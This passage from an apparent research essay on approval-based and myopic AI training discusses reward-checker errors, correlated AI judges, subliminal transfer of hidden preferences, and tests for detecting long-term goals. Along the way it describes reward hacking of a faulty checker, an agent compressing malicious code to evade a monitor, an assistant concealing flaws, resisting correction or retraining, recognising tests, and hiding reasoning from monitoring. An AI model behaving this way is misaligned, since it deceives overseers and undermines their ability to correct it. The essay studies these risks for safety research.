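Here r* is the correct reward for an answer (1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong), and r̃ is the reward the checker gives. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. A right answer therefore earns 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more than a wrong one on average. If both probabilities are 20%, this difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction.

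Real models sometimes tolerate a lot of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slow learning rather than collapse.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic problems with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. In another version, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code and made up the output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for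 a model trained with a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. That model mostly kept doing the arithmetic, because starting with "Certainly" doesn't interfere with it.

The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training. Similarly, the overseer who overrates budgets does no harm if the assistant never tries asking for one. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even when the checker made very few mistakes at first.

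These experiments support Demski's distinction between local and spreading errors, but they don't show that approval is safer than an ordinary reward. The models answered one question at a time, so the errors spread without any credit from later steps, and myopic training would not have prevented the spread.

### Biases that the overseer doesn't mention

Whether an overseer's mistakes cancel out depends partly on whether the overseer is a person or an AI model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says that human feedback is commonly described as "high-noise, low-bias", and that AI feedback is the opposite. People get tired and disagree with each other, while an AI model applies the same standards, including any mistaken ones, to millions of steps. But people also share some biases, such as a liking for flattery, so the contrast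 is somewhat overstated.

Developers could use a panel of several AI judges, but this helps less than the number of judges suggests. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

judges whose errors are unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 test items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 in a different panel, so ten judges were worth about 3.5.

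*Judging the Judges* (2026) studies rewards from such panels and warns that the trained policies inherit the judges' biases. Combining judges reduces biases that only one judge has, but not those they share.

Some of these biases come from the language model that developers build the judge on. Reward models are language models adapted to predict human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends".

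One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models before any preference training. The difference also persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

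They measured how the reward models score single words, not how policies trained on those scores behave. Still, an approval overseer built on such a model might have a similar leaning. Given the same written instructions, one overseer might slightly favor market reports that urge the client to expand, and another might prefer those that urge it to look after existing customers. Such a leaning would be a shared mistake in Demski's sense, because it would affect every report.

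### Preferences hidden in numbers

An AI overseer might also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with the task. In 2025, Cloud and other researchers reported that one language model can pick up another's preferences from apparently unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and largely follow it in their own experiments:

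1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for a few animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues produced it for more animals. In one case, the share of the Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% afterwards.

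However, the effect is easy to break. It largely disappeared when Nief and colleagues tested the student with different background instructions from those used in training. It also disappeared when they updated all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on.

Subliminal learning usually works best when teacher and student start from the same model. One hypothesis is that a model can't make some words more likely without also affecting unrelated ones. A teacher that loves cats would then write slightly different numbers, and a student with the same internal connections would become fonder of cats by learning those numbers. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. By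 changing how they trained the student, they also produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it.

### Can a preference pass through scores alone?

In approval training, the policy learns from scores for its own actions and needn't see anything the overseer has written, which leaves much less room for a hidden preference to pass from overseer to policy. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested an even narrower channel, in which the student learned only which of two replies the judge preferred.

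A neutral Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a second copy acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more likely the judge was to produce each sequence when they told it to love a particular animal. They labeled the sequence with the largest increase as better and the one with the smallest as worse. Then they trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels.

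The first student gave the target animal a higher probability than the second on 82% of the test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is close to chance. When the judge instead picked which of two sequences it preferred, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the labels no longer pushed the student toward the animal. The hidden preference seems to pass more easily through a judge's internal probabilities than through its stated verdicts.

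*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a setup closer to approval training. Two small student models wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge, a copy of the student's original model, had a preference for one animal and scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list itself. Training then made the student more likely to write the lists that scored best within a group of eight. Each list got one score, with no credit for anything that happened later, so this was a form of myopic training.

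To isolate the effect of the preference, Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs that differed only in which animal the judge preferred. They tried 48 combinations of model, task and animals and excluded two because the model rarely produced valid lists. The student clearly moved toward its own judge's animal in 17 of the remaining 46. The movement was small, and in a fairly typical case the odds of the student naming one animal instead of the other differed by about 7% between the two runs. The students' actual answers changed in only two combinations, and chance could explain that. The difference disappeared when both runs received the average of the two judges' scores.

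The judges' preferences affected their scores in ways that had little to do with animals. In the word task, judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number task, the animal affected whether they favored larger or smaller numbers. Judges built on other models showed similar effects, but in different places, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from those judges.

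The same method sometimes passed on harmful traits too. Kim and Choi instructed judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and tested 12 combinations. By the end of training, the student had clearly moved in the judge's direction in four of them and in the opposite direction in two. So a judge's trait may affect the student without the student copying it. The effect on the choices implied by the students' answers was at most one percentage point.

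An AI overseer that rates usefulness in words would probably pass on less than these judges did, because the judges' scores came directly from their internal probabilities. The traits in these experiments were also preferences and mannerisms, not plans for the future. Whether an overseer could pass on a hidden long-term aim this way remains untested.

### What disapproval can hold back

Disapproval works best against actions that look bad to the overseer at the time. Christiano's Arbital essay *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an AI that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. The user's disapproval is easy to predict. An approval-directed AI also shuts down when the user approves of shutting down, even if it believes it could do more good by staying on. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal, but the overseer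 can withhold approval from either.

To judge each step, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, as Christiano hoped to arrange. An overseer who knows less may not see what a harmful step is for. The overseer doesn't need to know more than the AI, however. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the AI's evidence, not which one actually does.

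Even then, MONA can prevent some harmful plans. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money and discovers it can send people ransomware, software that locks their files until they pay. A basic monitor catches the malicious code and penalizes the agent. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code to evade the monitor, because the money that arrives later reinforces the compression. Under MONA, that money doesn't reinforce the compression, and the overseer has no reason to approve of compressing malicious code.

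Disapproval is much less useful against the overseer's own biases. An overseer who overrates budget growth approves of each request for more money. Training can exaggerate this bias, because a small error in the scores is enough to make the assistant choose the overrated option every time. The assistant may then want a larger budget far more consistently than the overseer does. If no project during training reaches the limit that the overseer would put on growth, the assistant may also never learn of that limit.

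Hidden preferences are harder still, because the overseer would find nothing to object to in any single list of numbers. Kim and Choi suggest testing an AI judge before training begins, by giving it a trait and then the opposite trait and checking whether the difference in its scores would push the student in a particular direction. In their experiments, this test identified in advance the three combinations in which rudeness, harshness or persuasiveness had no detectable effect at any point. But it covers only traits that developers think to name.

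Hu and colleagues' method searches for an instruction that would explain the training data, without requiring a list of traits. In 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences, it found an instruction that named the teacher's favorite animal. It also worked on preference pairs that the researchers had selected from a real dataset to make models flatter users or misbehave, even though the trait had passed to a different model. They haven't tried it on scores that a judge gives while the policy is still changing, as developers would need to do for an AI overseer in approval training.

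## How can harmless inherited foresight be told from a new long-term goal?

An assistant with inherited foresight considers the client's future only as much as it expects the overseer to. News about that future should therefore change its choices only by changing the approval it expects. If such news changes its choices even when expected approval stays the same, the assistant has a long-term goal, which corresponds to a nonzero w in the earlier sum, approval + w × forecast of success.

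An AI can behave far-sightedly whether or not it has a long-term goal of its own, so that behavior can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about the reward for each proposal suggests plans and next steps. If the person can recognize good steps, even without being able to invent them, the AI gets the most reward by proposing steps that lead to the money. To an observer, it seems to be steering toward a result a year away. Carlsmith assumes that the AI can't seize control of its rewards, and suggests thinking of it as a succession of agents that each look only a short way ahead.

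Evidence that the assistant understands the overseer's aims also doesn't show whether it has a new long-term goal. A score predictor may need that understanding, since the scores depend on what the overseer wants for the client.

### Four tests

In an ordinary market report task, the overseer gives 9 points for checking the figures and 4 for skipping the check, and checking loses 1 point for the time it takes. Each test below changes one part of this setup. The assistant knows about the change and can't discuss it with the overseer before choosing.

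1. **Approval changes and consequences don't.** The overseer wrongly believes that a colleague has checked the figures, and will give 9 either way. Wrong figures would still disappoint the client.
2. **Consequences change and approval doesn't.** A fault has corrupted the database that the assistant checks against, so checking would put errors into a correct draft. The overseer will compare the draft with the same database, and so will still give 9 for checking and 4 for skipping.
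3. **Nobody will score the step.** The overseer will never judge this draft, although checking still costs 1 point for time.
4. **A long-term result costs approval.** The client needs rough figures within the hour, so the overseer will give 9 for skipping the check and 4 for doing it. Checking would put a more accurate report into circulation, too late for this client.

The table shows what the four internal processes described earlier would do. As before, the independent planner wants accurate reports to be in circulation.

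| Test | Habit policy | Score predictor | Faithful planner | Independent planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval changes | Checks | Skips | Checks | Checks |
| 2. Consequences change | Checks | Checks | Skips | Skips |
| 3. Nobody scores | Checks | Skips | Checks | Checks |
| 4. Result costs approval | Checks | Skips | Skips | Checks |

No two columns are the same, so together the tests separate the four processes in their pure forms. Only the second test distinguishes a habit from an independent planner. Only the fourth distinguishes the two planners, and it works because the tester guessed what the independent planner wants. If the independent planner instead wanted the client's firm to grow, the offer of an accurate but late report would not tempt it, and it would look like a faithful planner.

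*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* gives an example that suggests another version of the second test. An AI designing a laser sensor asks to buy a $225 safety standard, saying that it is unsure of the legal limits, though it may already know them. A score predictor would make the request whenever the request would look sensible to the auditor, while a planner would have a reason to make it only if it would learn something from the document. A tester who knew what the AI already knew could tell the predictor from the planner, but finding that out may be as hard as finding out what the AI wants.

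Some pairs remain that none of the four tests can separate:

- A faithful planner behaves like a score predictor that estimates what the overseer would say if she knew everything the assistant knows. Such a predictor would check in the first and third tests and skip in the second and fourth.
- A faithful planner also behaves like an independent planner whose preference agrees with the overseer's in every case the tester thinks of.
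- A habit policy can match any column if its training included similar cases.
- An independent planner that recognizes the tests can give the score predictor's answers, to keep developers from changing its preference.

### One case in full

Real policies may mix these processes, so a tester might prefer to estimate w. Take the project assistant that finds a flaw in its data. The overseer considers the flaw minor and announces the scores in advance: 0.50 for an honest report and 0.45 for concealment. With the same randomness as before, the assistant's chance of being honest is

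$$P(\text{honest}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.05 - w g)/0.1}}$$

where g is how much concealment raises its forecast of success.

The tester prepares three versions of the project files. In the first, the client has signed a contract and can't cancel, so concealment gains nothing and g = 0. In the second, the client's emails suggest that they will probably cancel if they hear of the flaw. The forecasts are the same as in the earlier example, so g = 0.7. In the third, the tester keeps those emails but tells the assistant that nobody will score the step, which removes the 0.05.

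| Weight on success | Honest if the client can't cancel | Honest if the client may cancel | Honest if the client may cancel and nobody scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 62% | 62% | 50% |
| w = 0.1 | 62% | 45% | 33% |
| w = 0.8 | 62% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The first two columns provide most of the evidence because the announced scores are the same in both. The tester needs about 130 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 62% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. The approval scores must be close together for this to work. In the earlier situation from training, where the scores differed by 0.3, a weight of 0.1 lowers honesty only from 95% to 93%, and detecting that would take about 1,800 runs of each version.

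The tester also has to check what the assistant believed. In separate conversations, she can ask it to predict the overseer's score and the client's reaction. If the emails changed its prediction of the score, perhaps because it expects the overseer to be upset about losing a client, then a drop in honesty could still be inherited foresight. If the emails didn't change its prediction of the client's reaction, the assistant may have missed them, and she couldn't infer anything about w from equal percentages.

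Suppose honesty drops to 45%. The assistant gives some weight to the project's success, but the overseer might want that too. So the tester adds a version with the same announced scores, but in which the overseer has decided that the project should end. If honesty rises to 62% or more, the assistant's concern seems to follow what the overseer wants. If it stays at 45%, the assistant wants the project to succeed whatever the overseer wants.

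### Cutting the link to approval

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this kind of experiment. It defines agents as systems that would act differently if they knew their actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on an icy three-square grid chooses to go left or right. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and the mouse learns of this, it chooses left instead. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe got wider.

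The mouse also responds to a change in how slippery the ice is, but only because its position is a means of getting the cheese. When the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues call a variable's influence on a decision *terminal* if it survives when the experimenter cuts the variable's downstream effects.

For the market report, the test is to cut the link between the client's satisfaction and the overseer's approval. Suppose the assistant learns that clients now prefer short reports but that the overseer's scores won't reflect this. If it shortens its reports anyway, its concern for clients is terminal; otherwise, the concern was inherited.

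It is easy to leave part of the link in place. The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* was rewarded according to a model of the user, and Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit such models to past users' clicks. A change in how people react to recommendations then changes the model, which changes the recommender's behavior. In the same way, changes in clients can affect an agent through an overseer who learns from past clients. The second test therefore has to hold the overseer's forecast fixed, or an agent that only predicts its score will appear to have a goal about clients.

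Inherited foresight resembles their account of an actor and a critic. The actor's only goal is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's goal is to make its advice match the actual reward. If the way actions affect the world changed but the critic's advice didn't, the actor would have no reason to behave differently. Normally, though, the advice would change and the actor would follow it, so the two together steer the world. Similarly, an assistant with no concern for clients could be part of a system that persistently pursues client satisfaction, with the overseer supplying the concern.

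The method requires changes that the system knows about and can adapt to. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies trained by reinforcement learning can't adapt after training, so the agent in their sense is usually the training process together with the policy. This causes a problem for testing MONA, because if researchers cut the link and then retrained the assistant, it would pursue approval, which is what the training reinforces. They would learn nothing about a preference that the original assistant had picked up. With a language model, they can describe the change in the prompt instead, which avoids retraining but depends on the model believing the description.

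The result also depends on which variables the researchers include in the diagram. If they leave out the real goal, the method labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal. So leaving out approval could make the overseer's forecast look like something the assistant values for its own sake.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. For a single choice among n options, their measure is

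$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". U is the proposed goal, and π_β(a | s) is the probability that a pursuer of U would take action a in situation s. The number β sets how reliably the pursuer follows U, and the formula uses the value that best predicts the agent's actions. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

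In training, an assistant that checks its figures every time would score 0.69 for both the goal of approval and the goal of accurate reports. Suppose a tester uses situations with equal stakes, and the two goals agree in half of them and conflict in the other half. If the assistant takes the approved option in 80% of cases, it scores 0.19 for approval and 0 for accuracy. But if the goals conflicted in every situation, it would score 0.19 for both, because the measure treats consistently avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that putting a minus sign on scores for avoidance would fix this.

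They also prove that if a policy can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it looks at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. This helps testers, because a policy that has a goal for next week must also show signs of having one for tomorrow. But it also means that a high score for accurate reports doesn't show whether the assistant wants accuracy for its own sake or as a means to helping the client's business prosper.

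When an agent achieves an easy goal, that is little evidence that it was pursuing the goal. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal and found that policies optimal for it scored lower for goal-directedness, since many other policies would have reached it too. Similarly, if a client likes nearly every draft, an assistant whose drafts please the client may not be trying to please them.

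To calculate the measure, researchers must choose the variables and run different policies in the environment. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes. The score can also change when the situations change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's might separate real goals from ones that only fit the behavior seen so far.

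### Applying this to language models

A language model may fail to act on a consequence because it is careless or incapable, and this would look like a weight of zero. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by first measuring what a model can do. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

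In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only roughly. If random choices give 15 cm on average and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, a model whose towers average 16.5 cm scores 0.75. The researchers estimated the full-ability result by testing measurement separately. Most models tested in early 2025 scored below 1. Models often took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat.

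This score measures how hard a model works toward a goal someone has given it, but does not measure any other goals it may have. It is useful here as a control. If the project assistant ignores the client's emails, the tester should check whether it also ignores emails that are relevant to the overseer's score.

Behavior can also continue after it stops being useful, even if no goal is behind it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% went toward the key.

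The model may have acted on an association that keys are usually worth having in mazes like this. That explanation is simpler than the one a crude version of the terminal test would give, which is that the model values keys for their own sake. An assistant that keeps pleasing clients after approval stops depending on it may also be acting on a learned association. The tester would have to check whether it finds new ways to please them when the familiar ones stop working. Arghal and colleagues also note earlier work showing that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments.

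### When the overseer changes their mind

Suppose the overseer wants a client's business to grow, and the assistant adopts the same goal. The overseer later concludes that growth is straining the business and starts to approve of advice to consolidate. The assistant still pursues growth, slanting its reports slightly in favor of it whenever this would reduce the overseer's approval only a little.

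One can argue that this is harmless. The overseer chose the aim and approved of many steps toward it, so it is more familiar than a goal that arose by accident. An assistant that drops its aims whenever the overseer's opinion changes would also follow an overseer who has been deceived or pressured.

On the other hand, an assistant that will go on wanting growth has a reason to stop the overseer from changing her mind and a reason to avoid retraining. It could, for example, keep her from noticing signs of strain by leaving them out of its reports. It would have both reasons whatever its aim was, because they arise from the aim persisting. The second argument seems stronger, because people most need to correct a system when they have discovered that its old aim was a mistake. Under the criterion, this is also a long-horizon goal, since the concern for growth no longer depends on approval.

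A tester should check whether the assistant follows the overseer's new instructions, and also give it a chance to influence her before she changes her aim, for example by letting it choose which evidence she sees. An assistant that accepts the new aim once she has decided might still have tried to prevent the decision.

### When the aim reaches further than the overseer looked

Developers often want an AI to care about consequences beyond those they scored in training. Carlsmith gives the example of a chatbot trained on short conversations to be harmless. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the developers want it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. People care about the world decades from now and want AI systems to avoid ruining it.

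But the scores do little to determine how an aim extends into the distant future. As shown earlier, even exact scores don't reveal the overseer's discount factor. Suppose the overseer discounts by 10% a year and the assistant has learned the same aim without discounting. The two will seldom disagree about reports whose effects arrive within a year. They will disagree if a client has to choose between a gain of 10 now and a gain of 50 in twenty years. The overseer values the later gain at 50 × 0.9²⁰, or about 6, and would choose the 10, while the assistant would choose the 50. The difference grows over longer periods, and so does the value to the assistant of money and influence it could use later.

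Whether such an aim is benign may depend on what it requires. Carlsmith notes that "the drinking water next year is not poisoned" describes a much broader range of futures than "my company makes a billion dollars by the end of next year". An assistant can usually respect a distant concern of the first kind by refusing to do certain things. It would have to keep steering events to bring about one particular distant result, and power would be more useful to it. A far-reaching rule against causing harm therefore seems much easier to accept than a far-reaching target, although an assistant that tried to prevent all harm by anyone would also have to keep steering events.

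### Tests that the policy recognizes

All four tests depend on what the assistant believes, especially the one in which nobody will score the step. Suppose a score predictor thinks there is a probability q that somebody will score the step anyway. It then expects −1 + 9q from checking and 4q from skipping, so whenever q is above 0.2 it checks and looks as if it cares about accurate figures.

Several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. A model that pays attention to monitoring may not believe a tester who tells it that nobody will score the step.

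Testers can read a model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions the client, the score or the test, but this is also becoming less informative. In tests reported by 凤凰网科技, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only 6-minute ones. Recent models are also better at leaving out content they are told to omit, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could weigh the client's future against its score without any sign of it in the text.

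Researchers could instead run a version of the second test inside the model, changing the assistant's representation of the client's reaction while holding its prediction of the score fixed. If the assistant's choice changed, the client's reaction would be affecting that choice apart from its effect on expected approval. The researchers would have to find both representations and change one without disturbing the other. Arghal and colleagues could read a rough map of the maze and some planned moves from their model's activations, but they already knew the model's goal because they had put it in the prompt.

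Finding an unknown goal this way would be harder. MacDermott and colleagues thought that understanding the algorithms inside a network might reveal its goals more robustly than its behavior does, but in 2024 they considered this research in its infancy. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many techniques for monitoring AI systems are still new, and researchers don't understand their limits well. Finding a route from the client's reaction to the choice that bypassed approval would be good evidence of a long-horizon goal, but finding no such route would be much weaker evidence against one, since researchers might have missed it.
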